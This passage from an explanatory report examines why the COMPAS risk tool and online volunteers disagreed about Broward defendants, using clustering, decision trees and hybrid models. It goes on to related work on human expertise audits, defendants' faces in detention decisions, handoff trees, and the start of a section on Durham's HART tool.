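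By late 2026 gpt-4o-mini was far behind the leading models, so its failure is weak evidence about how they would do with Dressel and Farid's descriptions. A test on the Broward defendants would also be hard to interpret, because the file has been public since 2016 and the outcomes could be in a model's training data.

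## Clustering and decision trees applied to the Broward disagreements

COMPAS and the online volunteers disagreed about roughly a third of the 1,000 Broward defendants, and each was right in about half of those cases. A court could predict more accurately than either if the recorded facts showed in advance which one to trust in each disagreement. Tan and colleagues looked for such facts using clustering and a decision tree, then tried to combine the two scores into a better forecast.

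### The eight cases

Each defendant falls into one of eight cases, depending on whether the COMPAS score was 5 or higher, whether the volunteers' score was 5 or higher, and whether the defendant was arrested again within two years.

| Case | COMPAS | Volunteers | New arrest | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Yes | Both |
| 2 | Low | Low | No | Both |
| 3 | High | Low | Yes | COMPAS |
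| 4 | Low | High | No | COMPAS |
| 5 | Low | High | Yes | Volunteers |
| 6 | High | Low | No | Volunteers |
| 7 | High | High | No | Neither |
| 8 | Low | Low | Yes | Neither |

In both case 3 and case 6, COMPAS predicts high risk and the volunteers predict low risk. The two cases differ only in whether the defendant was later arrested, and the same is true of cases 4 and 5. A method that distinguished case 3 from case 6 would therefore have to predict rearrest for the people on whom two reasonable forecasts conflict, which is hard.

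The volunteers flagged about 50 more defendants than COMPAS did, so about 185 of the roughly 320 disagreements fall in cases 4 and 5, and about 135 fall in cases 3 and 6.

### How mean-shift clustering works

Clustering groups defendants by how similar their recorded facts are. Tan and colleagues used mean shift, which *A comparison of bandwidth selectors for mean shift clustering* (2013) traces to a 1975 paper by Fukunaga and Hostetler. Cheng, in *Mean Shift, Mode Seeking, and Clustering*, describes it as a procedure that repeatedly moves each data point to the average of the points around it. In the simplest version, the one in scikit-learn's *MeanShift* (scikit-learn is a popular software library for machine learning), the steps are:

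1. Plot every defendant as a point, for example with age on one axis and prior offences on the other.
2. Choose a bandwidth, the radius that counts as "nearby".
3. Start at one defendant, average all the points within the bandwidth, and move to that average.
4. Repeat from the new position until it stops moving.
5. Do this from every defendant. Those whose paths end in the same place form a cluster.

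This example uses six invented defendants and a bandwidth of 5. Each defendant's position is written as (age, priors), and one year of age counts as much as one prior offence.

| Defendant | Start | After one move | After two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (24, 7) | (25.5, 8) | (27, 8) |
| B | (27, 9) | (27, 8) | (27, 8) |
| C | (30, 8) | (28.5, 8.5) | (27, 8) |
| D | (40, 0) | (41.5, 0.5) | (43, 0.33) |
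| E | (43, 1) | (43, 0.33) | (43, 0.33) |
| F | (46, 0) | (44.5, 0.5) | (43, 0.33) |

Defendant B is 3.6 units from A and C is 6.1, so the first average includes only A and B. C is 4.5 units from that average, close enough to be included in the next one, which is (27, 8) and doesn't change after that. The six defendants form two clusters, one of younger people with long records and one of older people with almost none.

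Carreira-Perpiñán (2015), in *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering*, prefers a smoother version in which every defendant counts towards the average, but distant ones count for less:

new position = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(−½(*d*ᵢ/σ)²)

Here *x*ᵢ is the position of defendant *i*, *d*ᵢ is the distance to that defendant and σ is the bandwidth. A defendant one bandwidth away gets a weight of 0.61, and one three bandwidths away gets 0.01. Placing a small smooth hill on every defendant and adding the hills together gives a landscape that is high where similar defendants crowd together. Each move goes uphill, so the paths end at peaks, and each peak defines a cluster.

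Tan and colleagues chose mean shift because the user does not have to pick the number of clusters, but the user still has to pick the bandwidth, which determines that number. With a bandwidth of 3, the six defendants above form six clusters of one. With a bandwidth of 25, they form a single cluster centred on a 35-year-old with about four priors, who resembles none of them. The units also affect the result. If age were measured in months and the bandwidth were still 5, there would again be six clusters. Carreira-Perpiñán advises trying a range of bandwidths, but Tan and colleagues do not report the one they used or how they scaled the facts. Carreira-Perpiñán's review also assumes continuous measurements, which suits age and number of priors better than sex or charge degree.

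### How a classification tree chooses its splits

A classification tree is built from labeled data, and here each defendant's label is one of the eight cases. The tree starts with all defendants in one group and splits them by a single fact, such as whether they have more than 1.5 priors (that is, two or more). As scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* explains, the algorithm tries the available facts and thresholds, keeps the split that leaves the labels in the two branches least mixed, and repeats this within each branch. It stops when a branch is too small or the tree reaches a set depth.

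A common measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each case:

Gini = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

Impurity is 0 for a group drawn entirely from one case and 0.875 for a group spread evenly over eight cases. An example with 20 invented defendants from three of the cases can illustrate how to compare possible splits.

| Group | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 4 | Total | Gini |
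|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 0 or 1 prior | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0.22 |
| 2 or more priors | 7 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 0.54 |
| Aged 32 or under | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.54 |
| Over 32 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 0.62 |

For everyone together, the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the impurity is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64. After the split on priors, the average impurity, weighted by the size of each branch, is

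(8/20 × 0.22) + (12/20 × 0.54) = 0.41

The split on age gives 0.58. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) expresses the same comparison as a drop in impurity. The drop here is 0.23 for priors and 0.06 for age, so the tree splits on priors.

A final branch, or leaf, takes the label of its most common case. If the invented tree stopped here, the leaf for people with two or more priors would be labelled "case 1", although a third of the people in it belong to case 4. Case 4 would appear nowhere in the tree's labels. The problem gets worse with eight cases, because a leaf can take its label from a case that includes little more than an eighth of its people. The counts in a leaf are therefore more informative than its label. Trees also lean towards whichever classes dominate the data, according to the scikit-learn documentation, which recommends balancing the classes first.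 In the Broward data, cases 1 and 2 together make up 49% of defendants.

### What the groups looked like

Clustering the defendants whom COMPAS and the volunteers both got right produced two clean clusters, which matched cases 1 and 2. Defendants in case 1 had an average of 7.9 priors and a mean age of 30.3, while those in case 2 had an average of 0.34 priors and a mean age of 40.6. Tan and colleagues call these the easy calls. The split is not very surprising, since COMPAS and the volunteers both relied mainly on priors and age, and the defendants they both got right will tend to be at the extremes of those measures.

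The other cases had no such separation. The table lists the characteristics that Tan and colleagues drew from the tree and the clusters, with thresholds converted to whole numbers.

| Case | Typical characteristics |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 12 priors |
| 2 | 0 or 1 prior, aged 24 to 48 |
| 3 | No priors, aged 24 to 48 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 priors, over 32 |
| 5 | Similar to case 4 |
| 6 | Similar to case 3 |
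| 7 and 8 | No pattern of their own |

Defendants whom COMPAS scored high and the volunteers scored low tended to have no priors, while those whom COMPAS scored low and the volunteers scored high tended to have a few. But these descriptions don't separate the disagreements from the easy calls, because everyone who fits case 3 also fits case 2, and everyone who fits case 4 also fits case 1. A 35-year-old with no priors could belong to case 2, 3, 6 or 8, so we can't tell from the table whether COMPAS and the volunteers disagreed about him, let alone who was right.

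Tan and colleagues name the type of crime charged as the main difference between cases 3 and 6. This was the clearest pattern within the disagreements, but it was weak. They built several trees, some of which had no leaf for case 6 or merged it with case 3. Some trees also had no leaf for case 5, whose members resembled those of cases 1, 4 and 7.

The defendants in cases 7 and 8, the 19% whom both COMPAS and the volunteers got wrong, resembled the other defendants. Tan and colleagues call them "unknown unknowns". On paper, a case 7 defendant looks like a case 1 defendant. Both COMPAS and the volunteers gave him a high score, presumably because people with records like his are usually rearrested, but he was not.

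The paper is inconsistent about the age of the defendants in case 4. Its main text describes them as tending to be younger than 32.5, but its summary table gives their age as over 32 and its appendix as older than 32.5. The table above uses "older" because two of the three passages support it. The discrepancy affects the most natural explanation of the disagreements.

### Age against record

One explanation is that COMPAS and the volunteers disagree when a defendant's age and record point in opposite directions. Youth and a long record both raise the predicted risk, so for a young defendant with no priors or an older one with several, the prediction depends on whether age or record gets more weight.

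The two sides need not even disagree about age for this to happen. Suppose that both subtract 0.1 points for each year over 20 but give priors different weights:

tool = 5.5 + 0.4 × priors − 0.1 × (age − 20)

volunteers = 4 + 1.0 × priors − 0.1 × (age − 20)

| Defendant | Tool | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 25, no priors | 5.0 (high) | 3.5 (low) |
| 25, three priors | 6.2 (high) | 6.5 (high) |
| 40, no priors | 3.5 (low) | 2.0 (low) |
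| 40, three priors | 4.7 (low) | 5.0 (high) |

With a cut-off of 5, the two invented scores disagree only about the mixed cases. The assumptions behind the scores are realistic, because Tan and colleagues found that age affected COMPAS scores and the volunteers' judgments similarly, while the volunteers gave more weight to priors.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) provide some further support in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, where they tried to reconstruct COMPAS from the Broward records. They plotted the raw score, before its conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, against age and traced the lowest score at each age. People with these lowest scores mostly had no criminal history, so the resulting curve should show the contribution of age alone. They estimated that ageing from 20 to 30 lowers the raw score by 0.56 and ageing from 50 to 60 lowers it by 0.21. After they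 subtracted the age curve, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained.

This conflicts with the models of Tan and colleagues, in which priors were the most important factor for both COMPAS and the volunteers. Rudin and colleagues argue that any model fitted only to ProPublica's variables can mislead, because it attributes to those variables the influence of questionnaire answers missing from the data. Their own method depends on assumptions about the form of the score that only the company could check. On both accounts, however, COMPAS gave a defendant's record less weight than the volunteers did.

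The Broward groups only partly fit this explanation. Cases 4 and 5 fit well if the defendants were over 32, because they had a few priors, which worried the volunteers, and were old enough for COMPAS to rate them low. The paper contradicts itself on their age, and if we chose "older" because it makes more sense, the group would no longer count as evidence for the explanation. Cases 3 and 6 fit on priors but not clearly on age. Under the explanation, the defendants should be young, but the tree puts case 3 between 24 and 48, the same range as case 2. These defendants may have been concentrated at the young end, since the reconstructed age curve differs by almost a full point between 24 and 48. Average ages for the disagreement cases would help to settle this, but Tan and colleagues give averages only for cases 1 and 2.

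Other differences could account for some of the same disagreements:

- The volunteers saw the current charge, which COMPAS leaves out according to Rudin and colleagues. They mention a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier record and got the lowest possible score.
- COMPAS draws on questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use, which the volunteers never saw. These could raise the score of someone with no priors and so produce cases 3 and 6.
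- Some COMPAS scores may simply be wrong. Rudin and colleagues found people with long or serious records and very low scores, and they suspect data-entry errors, although without the formula they could not confirm any. Such people would tend to land in cases 4 and 5.

So the conflict between age and record is a plausible account of the larger group of disagreements and an unproven one of the smaller.

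### Combining the two scores

Even if nobody can describe the groups neatly, a more flexible model might still find a useful pattern in them. Tan and colleagues tried three kinds of hybrid model.

The weighted average learns a weight for each score and adds the weighted scores. The direct model forecasts rearrest from both scores, the defendant's recorded facts, and the race, gender and age of the volunteers who judged the case. The indirect model uses the same information to forecast which of the two scores will be right, then uses that score's prediction. The researchers trained it only on defendants for whom the scores disagreed, because choosing between the scores makes no difference when they agree.

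The models were random forests, trained on 80% of the defendants and tested on the other 20%, and this was repeated for ten random splits. The table shows the results for the disagreements, using the scores from volunteers who did not know the defendant's race. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the ten splits, and "facts" includes the details about the volunteers.

| Forecast | AUC |
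|---|---|
| Direct hybrid (facts and both scores) | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
| Facts and volunteers' score | 0.59 ± 0.07 |
| Indirect hybrid | 0.56 ± 0.09 |
| Volunteers' score alone | 0.56 ± 0.05 |
| Random choice between the two scores | 0.55 ± 0.08 |
| Facts alone | 0.52 ± 0.07 |
| Weighted average of the two scores | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| Facts and COMPAS | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| COMPAS alone | 0.49 ± 0.06 |

The best hybrid reached an AUC of 0.60, and leaving COMPAS out lowered this by only 0.01, a difference far too small to be meaningful here. The larger gap between the hybrid and COMPAS alone, which scored 0.49, is also less impressive than it looks. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.70 over all 1,000 defendants, but does no better than guessing here because the comparison excludes everyone on whom the volunteers agreed with it, including all the easy cases.

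Results by race were noisier still. Among white defendants the highest AUC, 0.61 ± 0.14, came from choosing between the two scores at random.

When the researchers trained and tested the models on all defendants, the weighted average did best, at 0.74, against 0.72 for the volunteers' score and 0.71 for COMPAS. Averaging helps more there because forecasts that agree reinforce each other. Among the disagreements, one score is always high and the other low, so they largely cancel out. An oracle that always picked the better of the two scores would have reached 0.85, but it would still have been wrong about the 19% of defendants in cases 7 and 8.

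*The hybrid confirmation tree* tested a simpler rule on the same defendants. One volunteer and a regression based on age and adult priors each make a forecast, and if they differ, a second volunteer decides. The rule was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three volunteers and needed 44% fewer human forecasts, but the regression alone was more accurate than either.

Independent errors would have made the rule much more useful. If *h* is the accuracy of each volunteer and *m* that of the machine, its accuracy would be

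*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

With *h* = 0.62 and *m* = 0.65, the accuracies of a single participant and COMPAS in the original study, this gives 69%, better than either. In the actual data, volunteers agreed with the regression slightly more than with one another, as measured by kappa, so the regression added little that a second volunteer would not have. This pattern did not appear in the study's other five datasets, which included skin cancer, deepfakes and geopolitical forecasting.

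### Why the gain was small

Tan and colleagues offer four possible reasons for their hybrids' poor showing. They are not equally convincing.

First, the outcome is noisy because the file records arrests rather than crimes. This probably makes every forecast somewhat less accurate, but that is no reason to expect a hybrid to lose more accuracy than a single score.

The second is that the volunteers were not experts. Judges might do better, but the volunteers had help that judges lack. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute their relatively good performance to the immediate feedback on each answer and consider it likely to be an artefact of the study's design. (In the 2020 replication, though, feedback made only a small difference for the same outcome.)

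The third explanation is that rearrest is inherently hard to predict, or that the recorded facts contain too little information to predict it well. The lack of information seems to me the strongest explanation, and the experiment's design supports it.

 

The volunteers and the models used the same seven facts about each defendant, so the volunteers could contribute only a different way of weighing them. Many defendants also look alike when predictions depend mostly on prior record and age. A judge would have private information as well, but Tan and colleagues caution that physicians and judges have sometimes made worse forecasts by reacting to such information.

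The fourth is the small sample. The paper gives conflicting counts of the disagreements, but even with the highest, 340, each test used fewer than 70 people, too few to detect a modest improvement. Tan and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with more of the 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's file. That would narrow the margins of error, but new volunteers would still have no information beyond the same seven facts.

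## Why a cluster or a tree branch is not yet an explanation

The Broward groups alone do not support the conclusion that COMPAS and the volunteers disagreed about a 40-year-old with three priors because of his age and record. Saying that a group explains a disagreement can mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Many of the disagreements involve burglary defendants | Counts from the file |
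| Prediction | The tool and the judge will often disagree about future burglary defendants | A similar rate in cases not used to find the group |
| Cause | The burglary charge makes the judge depart from the tool | Answers about cases that differ only in the charge |
| Correctness | The judge is usually right about the disputed burglary defendants | Outcomes in the disputed cases, including those of detained defendants |

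Suppose a tool and the judges of one court disagree on 60% of burglary defendants and 25% of everyone else. The next table adds the time of the hearing, which the court's file leaves out.

| Disagreements | Night hearing | Day hearing | All hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Other charges | 21 of 30 (70%) | 54 of 270 (20%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |

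The description is accurate, and the prediction will hold as long as most burglary defendants appear at night. But the charge does not cause the disagreement, because the night judge departs from the tool just as often for other charges. The figures also don't show whether the night judge or the tool forecasts better.

The description of the Broward groups is mostly sound, apart from the contradiction over age in case 4. Tan and colleagues describe their tree's end nodes but don't report how often it sorts new defendants correctly, so the prediction is untested. Nobody varied the facts in the descriptions of defendants, so the cause is unknown. The hybrid models were a test of correctness, and in them the recorded facts alone ranked the disputed defendants barely better than chance. Correctness may be just as hard to judge from court files, since good and bad overrides can look alike there.

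### Labels and distances

The eight Broward cases are awkward labels because each one includes what happened over the next two years. On the day of the hearing, a court could run the tree on a defendant's recorded facts, but assigning the defendant to "case 3" would mean forecasting rearrest with a method that Tan and colleagues built to describe past cases.

The tree can also split defendants on features that predict only the outcome. Suppose COMPAS and the volunteers both score 40 defendants high, and 20 of them have a new arrest (case 1) while the other 20 do not (case 7). A split that separates the two cases would make the labels within each branch more uniform, so the tree would tend to include it, even though COMPAS and the volunteers agree about all 40. Labelling defendants by the two forecasts alone would avoid this. An analyst could then count separately how many people in each branch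 had a new arrest.

Clustering needs no labels, but its results depend on how the analyst defines similarity. In the earlier example of six defendants, changing the units or the bandwidth changed the number of clusters. The choice of facts matters as much. A 25-year-old charged with burglary, a 26-year-old charged with drug possession and a 45-year-old charged with burglary might each have one prior. Clustering on age and priors would group the two younger defendants, while clustering on charge and priors would group the two charged with burglary. Neither grouping is a mistake, so we can't treat either as the explanation just because the method produced it.

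### Unstable trees and equally good ones

The best split in a tree often beats the alternatives by a narrow margin, so a small change in the data can produce a different split. Suppose a tool and a judge disagree about 10 of 20 defendants, including 8 of the 10 with two or more priors and 7 of the 9 who are 30 or younger. Priors then separate the disputed cases slightly better than age does. If a disputed young man with no priors replaced a disputed older man with several, age would separate them better.

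| Possible first split | Average impurity, original data | Average impurity, one defendant replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more priors | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Aged 30 or under | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The first split changes from priors to age, and the later splits can change too, because each one divides only the cases in its own branch. A reader would think the disagreement was about youth, rather than about criminal records as they would have thought from the original tree.

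The two splits also fit about equally well. In the original data, the split on priors sorts 16 of the 20 defendants correctly, and the split on age sorts 15. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, listed every small tree that comes within a chosen margin of the best one. Their test data included the COMPAS records.

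Faddoul and colleagues note that two trees can look equivalent overall and still treat the same defendant very differently. They suggest that a designer might break ties by choosing the tree that relies on facts a court can debate in light of someone's circumstances, such as missed hearings rather than age. That is a sensible way to choose a tree for use in court, but it provides no evidence that missed hearings matter more than age.

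### Stand-ins and missing facts

When two variables are highly correlated, a model may rely on one in one sample and the other in the next, while its predictions hardly change. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) makes this point in a study of detention decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Two versions of a regression in the paper, using the same defendants and the same predicted chances of detention, illustrate it. With gender and age held fixed, the predicted chance for Black defendants is 0.3 percentage points higher than for white defendants, a difference that is not statistically significant. When the regression also includes skin tone, the predicted chance for Black defendants is 1.9 points lower than for white defendants, and darker skin is associated with a higher chance.

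When a tree is built without race, other facts can stand in for it. For example, a judge might depart from the tool for half of 100 Black defendants and a tenth of 100 white defendants, regardless of their records. If 60 of the Black defendants and 40 of the white defendants have two or more priors, the judge departs from the tool for 34% of the defendants with two or more priors and 26% of the rest. The tree could then split on priors, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the judge was reacting to criminal history.

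A tree can't include a fact that is missing from the file. In Mecklenburg County, the defendant's face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of what Ludwig and Mullainathan's models could predict about detention. An analyst working from ordinary court records could not have found this.

A tree fitted to a score adds its own distortion because it only approximates the score. Suppose a score is 9 − 0.1 × age and defendants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60. A tree with a single split at 40 gives everyone younger a 6 and everyone older a 4. It puts a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old two points apart, although their real scores are 5.1 and 4.9. Some scores do drop suddenly. Under the PSA, defendants lose two points on their 23rd birthday, which Faddoul and colleagues criticize as arbitrary. A reader who sees only the tree can't tell a real drop from one the tree introduced.

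### What partitions are good for

Partitions are still useful despite these weaknesses. A defence lawyer can follow a branch from top to bottom and dispute any step, which Faddoul and colleagues count among the main advantages of trees. The number of people in a leaf also shows where there is little data, which a risk score alone does not show. If 3 of the 9 people in a leaf had a new arrest, the rate is 33%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 70%.

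Partitions also suggest hypotheses. For example, the difference in charge type between cases 3 and 6 is weak evidence about what causes the disagreements, but it is worth testing in an experiment. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that producing hypotheses and testing them are separate tasks, and that nobody should expect one procedure to do both.

### Checks that strengthen a partition

The minimum check is to fit the partition on some defendants and test it on others, against a baseline that always gives the most common answer. COMPAS and the volunteers agreed on 68% of the Broward defendants, so a tree that predicts disagreement must be right more than 68% of the time to beat the baseline of always answering "agree".

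Ludwig and Mullainathan also divided their data by person rather than by arrest, so that nobody appeared in both the training and the test data. They set aside 19,009 arrests until the journal had accepted the article, because researchers who try many models can end up fitting those models to the test data too.

Bootstrapping tests whether a tree's splits are stable. The analyst draws several hundred new samples from the defendants, each the same size as the original and allowing repeats, and refits the tree to each one. If nearly every tree splits first on priors, that split is at least a stable feature of the data. If half of them split first on age, as could easily happen with the 20 defendants above, the analyst should report both splits.

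Shuffling the labels tests whether a method finds patterns in noise. The analyst reassigns the labels to defendants at random and refits the partition, so any pattern that appears is due to chance. If an analyst tests 20 independent and irrelevant facts, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Held-out tests, bootstrapping and shuffling all concern prediction. To support a claim about cause, researchers have to change one fact and keep the others the same. In the Dartmouth experiment with online volunteers, for example, they could have randomly assigned volunteers to read descriptions that differed only in whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor, then compared the forecasts. For a tool with a public formula, they would only need to change one input and recalculate the score.

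### Cases that look the same to an algorithm

A different approach tests whether people can distinguish cases that a tool cannot. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple version, which pairs cases with identical recorded facts and randomly swaps the expert's answers within each pair. If the expert uses only the recorded facts, or adds only noise, the swaps should improve accuracy as often as they reduce it. If the swaps usually reduce accuracy, the expert has useful information that is missing from the record.

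They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers treated each decision to admit a patient as a forecast that the patient would need urgent treatment, die or return to hospital. The doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the doctors.

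The physicians still had useful information that the tool lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the two decisions would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in 2. So a tool can be more accurate than an expert who has additional information. But the result shows only that this information exists, and the swap would have made no difference in the other 956 pairs.

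This test is hard to apply to bail decisions. A pair is informative only if the judge detained one of two similar defendants and released the other. Nobody can observe what the detained defendant would have done if released, so every informative pair is missing one outcome. The hospital study largely avoided this problem because the researchers could see which discharged patients came back, and specialists, rather than the emergency physicians, usually decided whether admitted patients needed urgent treatment. In criminal justice, the test would work better on forecasts that judges make about defendants who are then released anyway.

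Exact matches become rare as the number of recorded facts grows. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups in which no model from a chosen class is of much use. The class might contain eight existing algorithms, or every decision tree up to five levels deep. Within a group, every model *f* in the class must satisfy

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α

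where *X* is the recorded facts, *Y* is the outcome and α is a small number. Covariance, like correlation, is zero when two quantities have no linear relation. The condition therefore means that, inside the group, no model's forecasts have more than a weak linear relation to what happens.

If human forecasts do track the outcome within such a group, they can improve on every model in the class. The average squared error falls by at least 4 × Cov(human forecast, *Y*)², apart from a small allowance for α. Suppose that 50 of the 100 defendants in a group are arrested again, and a judge flags 50 people, 35 of them correctly. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the guaranteed reduction is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04. Giving everyone a 50% chance produces a squared error of 0.25, and using the judge's forecasts lowers it to 0.21.

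In the main experiment, eight algorithms and three radiologists looked for collapsed lung tissue in 500 chest X-rays. On average, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But among the 148 patients (29.6%) whom all eight algorithms flagged, the radiologists could identify some of the false alarms. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Collapse detected (of 106) | Patients without it cleared (of 42) | Correct (of 148) |
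|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that all three radiologists beat every algorithm in this group on a measure based on covariance, and also beat a baseline of shuffled labels. The gain looks less impressive in the table, where Radiologist 1 correctly cleared 18 patients but missed 17 real cases, and so got one more answer right than the algorithms. The "correct" diagnosis was also the majority vote of five other radiologists, which favours anyone who reads X-rays as radiologists do.

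These groups are better evidence of where human judgement helps than the branches of the Broward tree, because the method tests for that. They are not unique either, as the paper acknowledges, and they may be hard to describe. A doctor given the description "patients for whom all eight algorithms predicted yes" would know which patients to look at again but not what to look for.

### Information that changes no decision

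Even a person who knows more than the tool may not improve a decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that extra information is valuable only when it changes the best action. Suppose a tool estimates a 30% risk for a group of defendants, and a judge's private information divides them into two halves with risks of 55% and 5%. If the court detains people only when their risk exceeds 60%, it should release everyone with or without the judge's information. If the cut-off were 50%, the same information would justify detaining the higher-risk half.

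Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the original action after learning what the person knows. They illustrate this with five radiologists who each looked for five conditions, giving 25 combinations. When both kinds of error counted equally, a radiologist's opinion tended to matter more to the decision in cases where it added more information (the correlation averaged 0.48 over the 25 combinations). When the researchers raised the cut-off for treatment to a probability of five in six, there were 18 combinations in which the radiologist's opinion never changed the best action. Among the cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, the opinion made no difference 97% of the time on average.

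To decide which cases deserve a judge's attention, a court has to know the cut-off, and so how it weighs a needless detention against a new crime. Finding large disagreements, or even useful private information, isn't enough on its own.

### From photographs to named features

Ludwig and Mullainathan started with a model that nobody could interpret and used it to find features that other people could measure. Their data covered about 51,000 arrests in Mecklenburg County between 2017 and 2020.

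1. They trained a neural network to predict from booking photographs which defendants judges would detain.
2. They generated artificial faces and altered them to raise or lower the network's prediction, keeping the rest of each face as similar as possible.
3. They showed 54 online participants 50 pairs of these faces each. Participants guessed which person was more likely to be detained, received feedback and then described the difference. Their accuracy rose from near chance to 67%.
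4. Nearly 40% of participants mentioned how well groomed the person looked. A separate group of 343 people then rated the real photographs for grooming.
5. The researchers retrained the network on photographs matched for grooming and skin tone and repeated the procedure. About 22% of comments now described a heavy or full face.

They had first tried the method on a feature they already knew. When they altered faces to look older or younger, participants picked the older face 98% of the time, and most named age or hair colour as the difference. Anyone proposing a clustering method could run a similar test by planting a known difference in the data and checking whether the clusters recover it.

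Both named features were associated with judges' decisions. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the thinnest-faced. By comparison, detention rates for defendants charged with violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points. The main findings held up in the arrests the researchers had set aside. The evidence is weaker for grooming than for heavy faces. With demographics and ratings of traits such as competence held fixed, the association for grooming fell by about half and was borderline statistically significant, while the association for heavy faces barely changed. Raters may see well-groomed people as more competent, in which case each rating is partly a proxy for the other.

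To look for a causal effect, Ludwig and Mullainathan randomly altered artificial faces, attached randomly chosen criminal records to them and asked online participants whom they would detain. Participants were more likely to detain people who looked less well groomed or less heavy-faced. The effects were small, equivalent to differences of 4 and 6 percentile points respectively in a defendant's predicted rearrest risk. The participants were not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave the question of cause open.

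The judges might have been right to use faces if faces revealed risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this. The detention rate rose 0.70 percentage points for each one-point rise in the network's prediction, and 0.61 points for each one-point rise in predicted rearrest risk. If faces mattered only as a clue to risk, the rearrest rate should have risen 0.70/0.61 = 1.14 points for each one-point rise in the network's prediction, but among released defendants it rose only 0.61 points.

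Because of selective labels, rearrest can be measured only for defendants whom judges released. The judges' reliance on faces could still be justified if faces were much more informative about the defendants they detained, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong for that group as for the people released. The researchers find that implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake. Police may react to faces too, which would make the rearrest figures unreliable.

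This is far more evidence than a cluster or a tree provides, but the explanation is still partial. Grooming, heavy faces and all the previously known features together account for 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. The study also models detention decisions, not disagreements with a risk score. Explaining overrides this way would require modeling the difference between the tool's recommendation and the judge's order.

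### Handing uncertain defendants to the judge

Faddoul and colleagues propose a Handoff Tree, which sorts past defendants into groups to decide whether the tool or the judge should make a forecast. If outcomes in a group are consistent enough, the tool gives a new defendant in that group a risk label and its error rate. Otherwise, it gives no forecast and leaves the judge to assess the defendant. In their invented example of missed court dates, almost all defendants aged 33 to 60 with no earlier missed dates came to court, so the tool can make a confident forecast for that group. It leaves the assessment of defendants under 33 with one earlier missed date to the judge.

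Publishing the error rates is a good idea whether or not the rest of the proposal is adopted. In the example, 60% of the people labelled "high risk" did come to court, which a judge would be unlikely to guess from the label. Withholding a forecast in doubtful cases also prevents a judge from deferring to a number that means little.

The assumption that judges do better where the tool is uncertain is weak. Outcomes in a group may be mixed because the file leaves out something a judge can learn by asking, such as why the defendant missed the last hearing. Or nothing known at the hearing may predict the outcome, in which case the judge can only guess. In Broward, the volunteers were right in only about half of the disputed cases, though they had no private information. In the X-ray study, the radiologists added information even where all eight algorithms agreed, so a rule that referred only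 the cases on which the algorithms disagreed would have missed those patients.

Because trees are unstable, a defendant near the edge of a group might get a label from one tree but go to the judge under another. Faddoul and colleagues suggest averaging many trees to soften these edges, though this makes the result somewhat harder to read. They also recognize that the thresholds for handing a case to the judge determine how much the tool decides and how many people a community is willing to detain who would have come to court.

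Before adopting such a tree, a court could test the central assumption by asking judges to forecast outcomes for defendants in the uncertain groups, using everything available at the hearing, and comparing those forecasts with what the defendants did. This would work only for defendants who were released, so it would help most in a court that releases nearly everyone in those groups.

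## Police custody officers and the HART forecasts in Durham, England

In 2016, Durham Constabulary in north-east England ran a similar comparison with police officers instead of judges. Its custody officers and an algorithm, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), each forecast what arrested people would do over the next two years. Custody officers decide whether to bail suspects, hold them, prosecute them or deal with the offence outside court, so they had professional experience that the Broward volunteers lacked. They also recorded a forecast as well as a decision, which makes it easier to tell whether they disagreed with HART about the risk or had a different aim.

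### How HART sorted suspects

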